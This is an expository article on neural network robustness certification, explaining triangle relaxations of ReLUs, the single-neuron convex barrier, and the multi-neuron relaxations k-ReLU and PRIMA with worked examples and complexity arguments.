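# Joint convex relaxations of several ReLUs: k-ReLU and PRIMA

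## What certification asks for, and what is lost when each ReLU is bounded alone

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a network's behaviour on every input in some region, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Many networks apply the ReLU function, y = max(0, x), to each neuron of a layer, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Verifiers usually bound each ReLU separately, replacing it with a simple convex region that contains its possible input-output pairs. The verification methods k-ReLU (2019) and PRIMA (2022) bound small groups of ReLUs jointly, which takes more time but proves more properties.

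Adversarial examples are the usual motive for certification. They are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers look for such changes with attack algorithms, but a failed search is little evidence that stronger, untested attacks would also fail (Roth, 2021, *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*). Certification, also called verification, means proving that no such change exists within a stated limit.

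### The robustness question

An adversary may change each pixel of an image by up to a small number ε in either direction, independently of the other pixels. The possible results form a box around the original image, called an L∞ ball, and the network is robust on that box if it assigns every image in it the same class. The box contains too many images to run the network on each one. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the arithmetic for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel make 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

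A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the highest. Write f_t for the score of the correct class t, and f_j for the score of some other class j. The network is robust on the box B exactly when

min over x′ in B of [ f_t(x′) − f_j(x′) ] > 0, for every j ≠ t.

For ten digits, that makes nine minimisation problems per image. A proof needs only a positive lower bound on each minimum, not its exact value. The difficulty is finding a bound that is quick to compute and close enough to the exact minimum to be positive.

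### Unstable neurons and the triangle relaxation

A typical network alternates affine layers and ReLU layers. An affine layer, such as a convolution, computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A verifier can encode these linear equations exactly, so any loss of precision comes from the ReLU layers, and only from some of their neurons.

Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u over the box of images. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is y = x, and if u ≤ 0, it is y = 0. In both cases it is linear, and the neuron is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because some images put it on one branch and some on the other. An exact verifier has to consider both branches of every unstable neuron, so n unstable neurons produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. The general verification problem is NP-complete. According to Roth, Reluplex, an early exact verifier,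 can take several hours on a single data point for a network with 300 hidden neurons.

The cheaper course is a convex relaxation, a convex region that contains every pair (x, y) the ReLU can produce, and some it cannot. The smallest such region for one unstable ReLU over [l, u] is a triangle with three sides:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold because max(0, x) is at least as large as either of its arguments. The third side is the line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph never rises above this line because it is convex.

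For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper side is y ≤ 0.5x + 1. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1. In general, the worst error is at x = 0 and equals −lu/(u − l), so tighter input bounds shrink the triangle. Over [−0.5, 2], for example, the worst error is only 0.4.

The triangle is a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Its three inequalities are its constraint representation, and its three corners, here (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), are the vertex representation of the same set. The choice of representation hardly matters in two dimensions but matters a great deal in higher ones, as Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022) explain in *PRIMA*. Intersecting two polytopes is trivial with constraints, since one just combines the two lists of inequalities, but NP-hard with vertices. Taking their convex hull is trivial with vertices,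 since one just pools the corners, but NP-hard with constraints. Translating between the representations is also NP-hard in general, and one can be much larger than the other. For example, a box in n dimensions has 2n inequalities and 2ⁿ corners. A joint relaxation of several ReLUs needs both intersections and convex hulls, because it cuts a region along the ReLUs' branches and then takes the hull of the pieces.

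### The linear program, and what its answer means

With each unstable ReLU relaxed to a triangle, certification becomes a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The program has a variable for every input pixel and for the input and output of every neuron. Its constraints are the box around the image, the equations of the affine layers, y = x or y = 0 for each stable ReLU, and three inequalities for each unstable one. The objective is f_t − f_j, and if its minimum is positive for every wrong class j, the network is robust on the box.

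Each neuron's triangle depends on its bounds l and u, so the analysis computes these bounds layer by layer, starting from the input. The most precise method within this scheme solves two smaller linear programs per neuron, one for each bound, which takes a lot of computation when a network has many thousands of neurons.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. The LP is sound because its feasible region contains everything the network can do, so its minimum is at most the true minimum. It is incomplete because a negative minimum may come from a point that lies inside some triangle but that no image reaches, in which case the verifier can report neither a proof nor a counterexample. A complete verifier decides every property, given enough time. Some complete verifiers use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which adds a 0-or-1 variable for the branch of each unstable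 neuron. Others use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, for instance by fixing the branch of one neuron, and runs a fast relaxation on each case until all are settled.

Relaxations therefore matter to complete verifiers too, since a tighter one leaves fewer cases to split. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds and extra cutting planes, came first. They also caution that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real-number arithmetic. A running network rounds its numbers, so very close to a decision boundary its output can differ from the one the proof covers.

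### DeepPoly

LP solvers are slow on large networks, so DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced, doesn't use one. For every neuron, it stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, along with concrete numerical lower and upper bounds.

The triangle has two linear lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and DeepPoly keeps only the one that leaves the smaller area. This is y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise. Over [−2, 2], dropping the other bound doubles the area of the region from 2 to 4. Keeping both would be impractical because DeepPoly works by substituting bounds into one another. A sum containing p ReLU outputs with two lower bounds each would have 2ᵖ lower bounds, and the count would become unmanageable within a few layers.

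The substitution is easiest to follow on the toy network in the DeepPoly paper. It has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b. Both range over [−2, 2], so both are unstable, and their ReLUs give y₁ and y₂. The next layer computes y₁ + y₂ and needs an upper bound for it. Adding the largest values of y₁ and y₂ gives 2 + 2 = 4. DeepPoly inserts the linear bounds first:

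y₁ + y₂ ≤ (0.5x₁ + 1) + (0.5x₂ + 1) = 0.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) + 2 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The b cancels, and the bound drops from 4 to 3.

The same step explains why a verifier bounds the difference of two scores instead of each score separately. For this network, DeepPoly finds that one output lies in [1, 5.5] and the other in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the first output is larger. Back-substituting the difference cancels a term that both outputs share and gives the range [1, 4], so the first output is always larger.

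DeepPoly has become a standard method in the field and is known by more than one name. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes it as mathematically identical to CROWN, one of the methods on which α,β-CROWN builds.

### The single-neuron convex barrier

By 2019 there were many verifiers of this family, some using linear bounds, like DeepPoly, and others using the dual of the optimisation problem. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) put them into one framework and proved a limit on them all, called the single-neuron convex barrier. For ReLU networks, none can give a better bound than the LP with a full triangle on every unstable neuron and the tightest l and u that such LPs can supply.

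"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" measures how much this limit matters in practice. It reports solving the full triangle-based LP for a range of networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. One was an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained against adversarial examples and tested at ε = 0.1. Each method was used to bound the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as given or after some permitted change. An attack algorithm showed that the share was at least 15.86%, and an exact MILP solver, limited to an hour per problem, placed it between 16.25% and 34.37%. The best triangle-based LP could only show that it was below 61.59%, and a fast approximate method gave an upper bound of 71.34%. So for more than a quarter of the test images, the MILP solver found a proof of robustness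 and the LP did not.

The gap depends heavily on training and is largest for networks trained without regard to the verifier. When Salman and colleagues tested a network of the same architecture trained with a relaxation-based method, the LP gave 17.24% at ε = 0.1, compared with an exact answer of 14.45%.

Treating ReLUs one at a time relaxes the layer to the Cartesian product of their triangles, in which any point of the first triangle may go with any point of the second. Salman and colleagues proved that this product is already the convex hull of the layer when the layer's inputs fill their whole box, so nothing is lost in that case. But the neurons of a layer all compute from the same earlier values, so their inputs hardly ever fill the box, and the product can then be looser than the hull.

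In the toy network, x₁ and x₂ can each reach 2, but not together, since x₁ + x₂ = 2a is at most 2. The LP contains the equations for x₁ and x₂, so it rules out the corner (2, 2). However, the upper side of each triangle depends only on the range of its own input, so excluding the corner does not lower it. At a = 1 and b = 0, both ReLUs have input 1 and output 1, but each triangle allows an output of 1.5. The best upper bound the full LP can give on y₁ + y₂ is therefore 3, while the true maximum is 2.

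Such losses compound in a real network. According to Müller and colleagues, the product of triangles has a larger volume than the layer's optimal hull, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A loose bound in one layer also widens the intervals [l, u] in the next, which makes the triangles there larger.

Building the network differently does not always avoid this loss. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes even max(x, y) in such a way that triangles give exact bounds on every box. The obvious construction is y + ReLU(x − y). With both inputs in [0, 1], the triangle allows the ReLU to reach 0.5(x − y) + 0.5, so the total can reach 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Grouping ReLUs would not help this network because it has only one, and the relaxation loses the dependence between that ReLU and the y added afterwards.

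Several methods get around the barrier. Semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation, can account for interactions within a layer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one ReLU at a time, but together with the affine step before it. The most direct way to address the loss in the toy network is to relax y₁ and y₂ together, over the region that x₁ and x₂ actually occupy.

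Singh, Ganvir and colleagues proposed k-ReLU in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). The method takes a group of k unstable neurons from one layer, bounds their inputs with inequalities that link them, and computes a convex hull for all k ReLUs at once. It then adds the resulting multi-neuron constraints to those already in the LP. With k = 1, it reduces to the triangle relaxation. PRIMA, by Müller and colleagues, also groups neurons, but it lets the groups overlap and approximates their hulls, so it can use many more groups. Neither method aims at exact answers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that for some networks, even taking the optimal convex hull of each whole layer in turn gives inexact bounds.

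## A joint relaxation of two ReLUs, worked by hand

Two ReLUs, y₁ = max(0, x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₂), are enough to show the whole effect. Suppose their inputs satisfy

|x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2.

This region is a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Singh and colleagues open the k-ReLU paper with it, written as the four linear inequalities −2 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2. The toy network in the previous section produces exactly this region, because x₁ + x₂ = 2a and x₁ − x₂ = 2b, where a and b vary independently over [−1, 1]. Bounding x₁ and x₂ separately gives the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], which has twice the area of the diamond.

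### Five points

The axes x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 cut the diamond into four triangles. Neither input changes sign within a triangle, so both outputs are linear functions of the inputs there, and their values at the three corners determine their values throughout the triangle.

| Signs of x₁, x₂ | Outputs | Corners as (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ | (0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2) |
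| +, − | y₁ = x₁, y₂ = 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0) |
| −, + | y₁ = 0, y₂ = x₂ | (0, 0, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2) |
| −, − | y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0) |

The table has twelve entries but only five different points:

(0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0).

Their convex hull is the tightest convex relaxation of the two ReLUs over the diamond. It is four-dimensional because there are two inputs and two outputs.

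### Five inequalities

A linear program needs this hull as inequalities. A point belongs to the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the five points, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Let w₀, w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ be the weights, in the order of the list above. Then

x₁ = 2w₁ − 2w₃, x₂ = 2w₂ − 2w₄, y₁ = 2w₁, y₂ = 2w₂.

These equations have only one solution for the weights:

- w₁ = y₁/2
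- w₂ = y₂/2
- w₃ = (y₁ − x₁)/2
- w₄ = (y₂ − x₂)/2
- w₀ = 1 − w₁ − w₂ − w₃ − w₄ = 1 − (2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂)/2

Requiring each weight to be at least 0 gives the complete constraint representation:

- y₁ ≥ 0
- y₂ ≥ 0
- y₁ ≥ x₁
- y₂ ≥ x₂
- 2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2

Singh and colleagues list these five inequalities for 2-ReLU. Four are the lower sides of the two triangles. Only the last links the two neurons, and it makes the upper sides of the triangles redundant.

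That last inequality is the diamond itself in another notation. For every number x,

|x| = 2·max(0, x) − x,

since the right-hand side is 2x − x = x for positive x and 0 − x = −x for negative x. Replacing |x₁| by 2y₁ − x₁ and |x₂| by 2y₂ − x₂ turns |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 into 2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2. The joint relaxation thus carries a relation between the inputs over to the outputs.

The triangles cannot do this. Over [−2, 2], the upper side of a triangle is y ≤ 0.5x + 1, or 2y − x ≤ 2. Adding the two upper sides gives

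2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 4,

and no cleverer combination of the triangles' inequalities improves on it. The point x₁ = x₂ = 0, y₁ = y₂ = 1 satisfies both triangles, and there the expression equals 4. Its inputs are at the centre of the diamond, so adding the diamond's own inequalities to the linear program does not remove it either.

The joint relaxation is tighter than the two triangles everywhere in the diamond. At x₁ = x₂ = −1, for example, both true outputs are 0. The joint relaxation gives 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 2 − 2 = 0, which forces both outputs to 0, while each triangle allows up to 0.5. Integrating over the diamond gives a four-dimensional volume of 2/3 for the joint hull and 10/3, five times as much, for the product of the triangles restricted to the same inputs.

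In the PRIMA paper, Müller and colleagues cut off the top of the diamond at x₂ ≤ 1.2. The hull then needs six inequalities: the same five as before and y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75, which is the upper side of the triangle for the shorter interval [−2, 1.2]. A tighter bound on a single input therefore tightens that neuron's triangle but doesn't change the relation between the neurons, and the hull has to include both.

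### A property that needs the joint constraint

Singh and colleagues put the same pair of ReLUs into a small network to show that the extra inequality can decide a proof. The first layer is that of the toy network, with x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b. (The paper numbers its neurons from x₁ to x₁₀, so its x₃ and x₄ are the ReLU inputs x₁ and x₂ here. The later neurons keep the paper's numbers.) The next layer computes

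x₇ = y₁ + 2y₂ and x₈ = y₂ + 1.5,

and two more ReLUs give the outputs x₉ = max(0, x₇) and x₁₀ = max(0, x₈). Neither x₇ nor x₈ can be negative, so these last ReLUs are stable, and x₉ = x₇. The task is to prove that x₉ ≤ 4 for all inputs.

With the upper sides of the triangles,

x₇ ≤ (0.5x₁ + 1) + 2(0.5x₂ + 1) = 0.5(a + b) + (a − b) + 3 = 1.5a − 0.5b + 3 ≤ 5.

DeepPoly finds this bound by back-substitution, and the proof fails. Solving the full LP with complete triangles doesn't help. At a = 1 and b = −1, the ReLU inputs are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, and the triangles allow y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2, which gives x₇ = 5.

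Dividing the joint inequality by 2 gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 1 + a ≤ 2.

The bound y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 recovers the precision lost in the toy network, where triangles gave only y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3. Since y₂ ≤ 2 as well, x₇ = (y₁ + y₂) + y₂ ≤ 4, which proves the property. The bound on x₇ cannot be lower, because the input a = 1, b = −1 gives y₁ = 0, y₂ = 2 and x₇ = 4. The caption of the paper's figure gives the property as x₉ ≤ 2, but this input shows that the 2 should be 4.

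The joint constraint does not tighten the upper bound on x₈, which is 3.5 with either relaxation. Only one ReLU contributes to x₈, and the triangle is already the exact convex hull of a single ReLU's input and output.

The joint bound on x₇ is exact because a linear expression reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, and every corner of this hull is a true input-output pair of the two ReLUs. At the five corners, y₁ + 2y₂ equals 0, 2, 4, 0 and 0. The same reasoning applies to any network with one hidden layer if the group includes all of its unstable neurons and the verifier uses the exact set of inputs they can receive together. Baader and colleagues use this to prove that every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable on an interval can be represented by a single-layer ReLU network that such a relaxation bounds exactly.

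The argument can fail with a second hidden layer, because the hull may contain combinations of outputs that the first layer never produces. In an example by Mao and colleagues, two ReLUs can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never their midpoint, (1, 1). The next layer computes |y₁ − 1| + |y₂ − 1|. The true minimum is 1, but any convex relaxation of the first layer must include (1, 1), where the expression is 0. The small network does not have this problem because its pairs (y₁, y₂) fill the whole triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is convex.

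### Why a box of inputs leaves nothing to gain

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ can take any pair of values in the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. Salman and colleagues proved that the joint hull is then no tighter than the two triangles. Their proof uses the linear inequalities that describe a hull, but a short proof with weighted averages also works.

Let G₁ be the graph of the first ReLU, the set of pairs (x₁, y₁) with y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and x₁ in its interval, and let G₂ be the graph of the second. The convex hull of each graph is a triangle. Over a box, any point of G₁ can occur with any point of G₂, so the possible combinations form the product G₁ × G₂. We claim that the convex hull of this product equals the product of the two hulls.

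1. The product of the two triangles is convex and contains G₁ × G₂. It therefore contains the hull of G₁ × G₂.
2. Conversely, let p be any point of the first triangle and q any point of the second. Then p is an average of points pᵢ of G₁ with weights λᵢ, and q is an average of points qⱼ of G₂ with weights μⱼ. The pair (p, q) is the average of all pairs (pᵢ, qⱼ) with weights λᵢμⱼ. These weights are at least 0 and add up to 1, and every pair (pᵢ, qⱼ) belongs to G₁ × G₂. So (p, q) lies in the hull.

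The same proof works for any number of ReLUs and for intervals of any length, and it does not use the shape of the ReLU. Salman and colleagues state the result for every layer in which no two outputs share an input, which includes sigmoid layers and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows.

Step 2 also explains what the diamond changes. The point x₁ = x₂ = 0, y₁ = y₂ = 1, which the triangles allow and the joint hull excludes, is the plain average of the four box corners with their outputs:

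(2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 0), (−2, 2, 0, 2), (−2, −2, 0, 0).

None of these corners satisfies |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2, so we can no longer average them to obtain the point, which now lies outside the hull.

Any tightness that a joint relaxation gains over triangles therefore comes from relational constraints, inequalities that link the inputs of different neurons. If a verifier has only a separate interval for each input, grouping ReLUs does not tighten the relaxation, however large the groups.

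k-ReLU leaves stable neurons out of its groups, so it can miss a useful relation that involves one. The earlier network for the larger of two numbers in [0, 1], written here as q + max(0, p − q), has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU gives the same upper bound of 1.5 as the triangle. Mao and colleagues consider a stronger relaxation that also includes the stable neuron carrying q. The ReLU's input and q add up to p, which is at most 1. The stronger relaxation therefore includes max(0, p − q) ≤ 1 − q, which gives the exact upper bound of 1 on the output.

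### The theorem on strict improvement

Singh and colleagues generalize this comparison in Theorem 3.1 of their paper. Let S be the convex set that the verifier has computed for the network up to the inputs of the current ReLU layer. For each group of neurons, let P be a polytope that contains all the inputs the group can receive according to S. P combines the interval bounds that the triangles use with relational constraints, which k-ReLU gets from a fast verifier such as DeepPoly. For every group, k-ReLU computes the joint hull of the group's ReLUs over P, and it then intersects all these hulls with S. The triangle relaxation does the same with the full box in place of P. According to the theorem, if P is strictly smaller than the box for at least one group, the k-ReLU relaxation is strictly smaller than the triangle relaxation.

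Half of this follows from the box argument. Over the full box, the joint hull is the product of triangles, and shrinking the set of inputs cannot enlarge the hull. So k-ReLU is never less precise than triangles with the same intervals.

The printed proof does not justify the word "strictly" for the final relaxation. It shows that a group's hull is strictly smaller than the product of its triangles, which is true, if only because the hull excludes some inputs that the box allows. But the final relaxation is the intersection with S, and S may already exclude those inputs, so the strict difference can disappear.

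A network that Mao and colleagues use for another purpose provides a counterexample. It feeds one number x in [−1, 1] to two ReLUs and subtracts their outputs, so the result is always 0. Triangles bound the result only between −0.5 and 0.5, because at x = 0 they allow y₁ = 0.5 together with y₂ = 0. With the exact relation x₁ = x₂, the joint hull contains only points with y₁ = y₂, and the bound is exactly 0. If the verifier finds only the looser relation |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1, this cuts two corners off the box, so the condition of the theorem holds. But the point (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) = (0, 0, 0.5, 0) is the midpoint of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0), whose inputs both satisfy the looser relation. Every other point that the triangles allow on the line x₁ = x₂ is a similar average, so the joint relaxation is no tighter than the triangles there, and the bound stays at 0.5.

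For a pair of unstable neurons, the strict statement does hold if P is exactly the region of inputs that S allows and the intervals are as tight as possible. There are two cases:

- P has a corner that is not a corner of the box. At that corner the joint hull permits only the true outputs, while at least one triangle permits a whole interval.
- All corners of P are corners of the box. P is then either half of the box or just a diagonal, and in both cases one of its edges is a diagonal of the box. At the midpoint of that edge, the joint hull allows y₁ to reach its upper bound only if y₂ does so too. The triangles let the two outputs vary independently.

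The diamond belongs to the first case, since its corner (2, 0) is not a corner of the box. In a real network, P is usually larger than the exact region. Singh and colleagues write, right after the theorem, that k-ReLU is "typically" strictly more precise. The precision a group gains depends on how tightly the verifier can bound the relations between the group's inputs.

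## Why the exact convex hull of a whole layer is out of reach

The joint relaxation of two ReLUs over the diamond took five points and five inequalities. The same construction works for any number of ReLUs, so in principle a verifier could relax all the unstable neurons of a layer together. But the computation required grows so fast with the number of neurons that PRIMA typically works with groups of three or four.

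### The best relaxation of one layer

Take a layer with n unstable ReLUs. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be their inputs, and let P be a polytope containing every combination of inputs that the verifier considers possible. The best convex relaxation of the layer is the convex hull of its graph over P:

conv { (x, ReLU(x)) : x in P }.

Here ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. With n inputs and n outputs, the hull lies in a space of 2n dimensions.

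As with the diamond, the graph consists of flat pieces, one for each pattern of input signs that occurs in P. There are 2ⁿ sign patterns, so the best relaxation is the convex hull of up to 2ⁿ pieces.

Singh and colleagues define the best relaxation in the same way, except that their hull also includes the variables of all earlier layers, so it can constrain the relationship between the new outputs and those variables more tightly. If P is exactly the set of inputs that the earlier layers allow, both versions give the same bounds on any linear expression in the layer's own inputs and outputs.

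### Pieces, corners and inequalities

Larger layers make this hull harder to compute for several reasons, the most obvious being the number of pieces. A layer with 100 unstable neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns, or about 10³⁰. Fewer can occur when the layer has fewer inputs than neurons. If the first layer of the toy network had 100 neurons instead of two, each would change sign along a line in the (a, b) plane, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 regions. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and when a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2ⁿ sign patterns of its n neurons are possible.

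The input polytope can also have far more corners than inequalities. The upper bound theorem, which Peter McMullen proved in 1970, gives the maximum number of corners for a polytope with m inequalities in d dimensions. This maximum is m in two dimensions, 2(m − 2) in three and m(m − 3)/2 in four. For any fixed d it grows like m^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. Cutting the polytope into pieces adds corners. A cube centred on the origin has 8 corners, but its eight pieces have 27 distinct corners in total.

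The third difficulty is switching between the two representations of a polytope. Cutting P into pieces is easy with inequalities, but taking the hull of the pieces is easy with corners. To restrict P to x₁ ≥ 0, the verifier just adds that inequality to the list. Cutting is harder with a list of corners because a cut creates new ones. For example, the origin is a corner of all four pieces of the diamond, but not of the diamond itself.

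The convex hull can need inequalities that are not in the description of any piece, even for a single ReLU. The graph of a ReLU has one piece with y = 0 and l ≤ x ≤ 0, and another with y = x and 0 ≤ x ≤ u. Its hull is a triangle, and the inequality for the upper side, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), depends on both l and u and appears in neither description.

A direct computation therefore cuts P with inequalities, lists the corners of every piece, pools them and converts the result back into inequalities for the linear program. Chazelle (1993), in *An Optimal Convex Hull Algorithm in Any Fixed Dimension*, gave an algorithm that computes the hull of v points in d dimensions in time

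O(v log v + v^⌊d/2⌋).

Chazelle used duality, which exchanges corners and inequalities, to obtain the corresponding bound for converting inequalities into corners. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, because the hull of v points can have on the order of v^⌊d/2⌋ inequalities, and writing them down takes that long.

For a layer, d = 2n, so the exponent in Chazelle's formula is n. The number of points v can also be exponential in n, and Müller and colleagues conclude that computing the hull of a whole layer is intractable. The formula describes growth in v for a fixed d and omits a constant factor that depends on d, so it does not give actual running times as layers grow.

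The table below shows how quickly these quantities grow with k, the number of ReLUs in a group. k-ReLU and PRIMA describe a group's inputs by octahedral constraints, which are bounds on every sum of the inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. There are 3ᵏ − 1 of these constraints, because each input has three possible coefficients and the all-zero case is left out. Roth counts 2k of them as ordinary interval bounds and the rest as relational. The last column gives the upper bound theorem's limit on the number of vertices of a k-dimensional polytope with that many inequalities, before any cutting.

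| k | Sign patterns, 2ᵏ | Dimension of the hull, 2k | Octahedral constraints, 3ᵏ − 1 | Most corners the input polytope can have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 26 | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 80 | 3,080 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 242 | 56,882 |

For k = 3, octahedral constraints can reach the limit on the number of corners. With suitable bounds, the 26 inequalities form a truncated cuboctahedron, which has 26 faces and 48 corners. For k = 4 and k = 5, the limit applies to any polytope with the same number of inequalities, and octahedral constraints may not be able to reach it.

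### Two regions with short descriptions

These are worst cases, and some hulls are much simpler. Suppose the inputs fill a box, with each xᵢ between lᵢ < 0 and uᵢ > 0. At a corner of a piece, every xᵢ equals lᵢ, 0 or uᵢ, so there are 3ᵏ corners in total, and all of them are corners of the hull. But Salman and colleagues proved that the hull is the product of k triangles, so it needs only 3k inequalities. For k = 5, the hull has 243 corners in ten dimensions and needs 15 inequalities, while the upper bound theorem allows about 6.2 billion for that many corners.

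Now take the diamond in k dimensions,

|x₁| + … + |x_k| ≤ r.

Without the absolute values, this is 2ᵏ inequalities, one for each choice of signs. Its pieces have very few corners, though. Each piece has the origin and one point on each axis, at distance r, so all the pieces together have only 2k + 1 different corners. With their outputs added, these are 2k + 1 points in 2k dimensions, and they do not all lie in one hyperplane. Such points form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, which always has as many sides as corners. The weighted-average calculation from the two-ReLU case gives its inequalities:

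- yᵢ ≥ 0 for every i
- yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i
- 2(y₁ + … + y_k) − (x₁ + … + x_k) ≤ r

For k = 2 and r = 2, these are the five inequalities found earlier. For k = 100, there are only 201, although the region has 2¹⁰⁰ pieces.

| Input region | Inequalities for the inputs | Pieces | Corners of the hull | Inequalities of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2k | 2ᵏ | 3ᵏ | 3k |
| Diamond | 2ᵏ | 2ᵏ | 2k + 1 | 2k + 1 |

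Over the diamond, the joint hull is much tighter than separate triangles, and the difference grows quickly with k. The volume given by separate triangles is 5 times that of the joint hull for k = 2, 47 times for k = 3 and 11,389 times for k = 5. So larger groups can be worth using, and the number of pieces alone does not rule them out.

### Why no shortcut works for every layer

For both regions, we could write down the hull without going through the pieces one by one. A method that did this for any layer would also solve max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two sets so that as many edges as possible run between them.

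We can turn a graph into a ReLU layer by giving each vertex i a network input aᵢ between −1 and 1, and each edge between vertices i and j a ReLU with input x = aᵢ − aⱼ and output y. Since 2y − x = |x|, the sum of 2y − x over all edges equals the sum of |aᵢ − aⱼ|. This sum is convex in the network inputs, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the input box, where every aᵢ is −1 or 1. An edge then contributes 2 if its ends have different signs and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is twice the size of the largest cut.

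The sum is linear in the layer's inputs and outputs, and every corner of the layer's exact hull is a true input-output pair, so maximising the sum over the hull would give exactly this number. If an algorithm could always describe the hull in polynomial time, a linear program could solve max-cut in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

### The cost of using the hull

A long list of inequalities would slow the verifier even if computing the list took no time. Each inequality adds a row to the linear program, and the verifier has to solve many such programs for each image. The rows also become denser, because a joint constraint on k ReLUs can involve 2k variables, while a side of a triangle involves only two.

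Many of these rows matter little for any particular objective. In a linear program with N variables, N tight inequalities are enough to fix a corner where the optimum occurs. We can't tell in advance which ones they will be, so the solver has to handle all the rows.

Groups of three ReLUs in a real network need many more inequalities than the 9 for a box or the 7 for a diamond. On one MNIST network, Müller and colleagues counted an average of 156 inequalities per group for the exact hulls and 44 for PRIMA's approximate hulls. Using the approximate hulls made the final linear program about eight times faster to solve without losing any proofs.

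A linear program can also represent a hull without converting its corners into inequalities, by expressing each point of the hull as a weighted average of one point from each piece. Each piece needs its own copy of the variables, however, so a whole layer would need up to 2ⁿ copies.

### Many small hulls

k-ReLU and PRIMA compute hulls for small groups of neurons and intersect them. This is sound because each group's hull contains everything that its own neurons can do, so the true behaviour of the layer lies in all the hulls at once. To intersect the hulls, the verifier just appends the inequalities of all groups to the linear program.

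Dividing 100 unstable neurons into separate groups of three gives 33 groups, with one neuron left over. Each group has at most eight pieces in six dimensions, so the groups have at most 264 pieces in total, compared with up to 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole layer. For a fixed group size, the work grows with the number of groups. Using every possible group of three would mean computing 161,700 hulls, so the verifier still has to choose which groups to use.

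Four ReLUs are enough to see how much precision small groups recover. Suppose their inputs can take any values with |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 2, and the verifier needs an upper bound on y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄. The true maximum is 2. For any group of these neurons, the inputs again fill a diamond with r = 2, so the group's joint constraint is

2 × (sum of its outputs) − (sum of its inputs) ≤ 2.

Adding these constraints over the groups, and using the fact that the four inputs sum to at most 2, gives the best bound each grouping can achieve:

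| Groups | Upper bound on the sum of outputs |
|---|---|
| Four separate triangles | 5 |
| Two disjoint pairs | 3 |
| All six pairs | 3 |
| One group of three, one ReLU alone | 3 |
| All four groups of three | 7/3 |
| All four ReLUs together | 2 |

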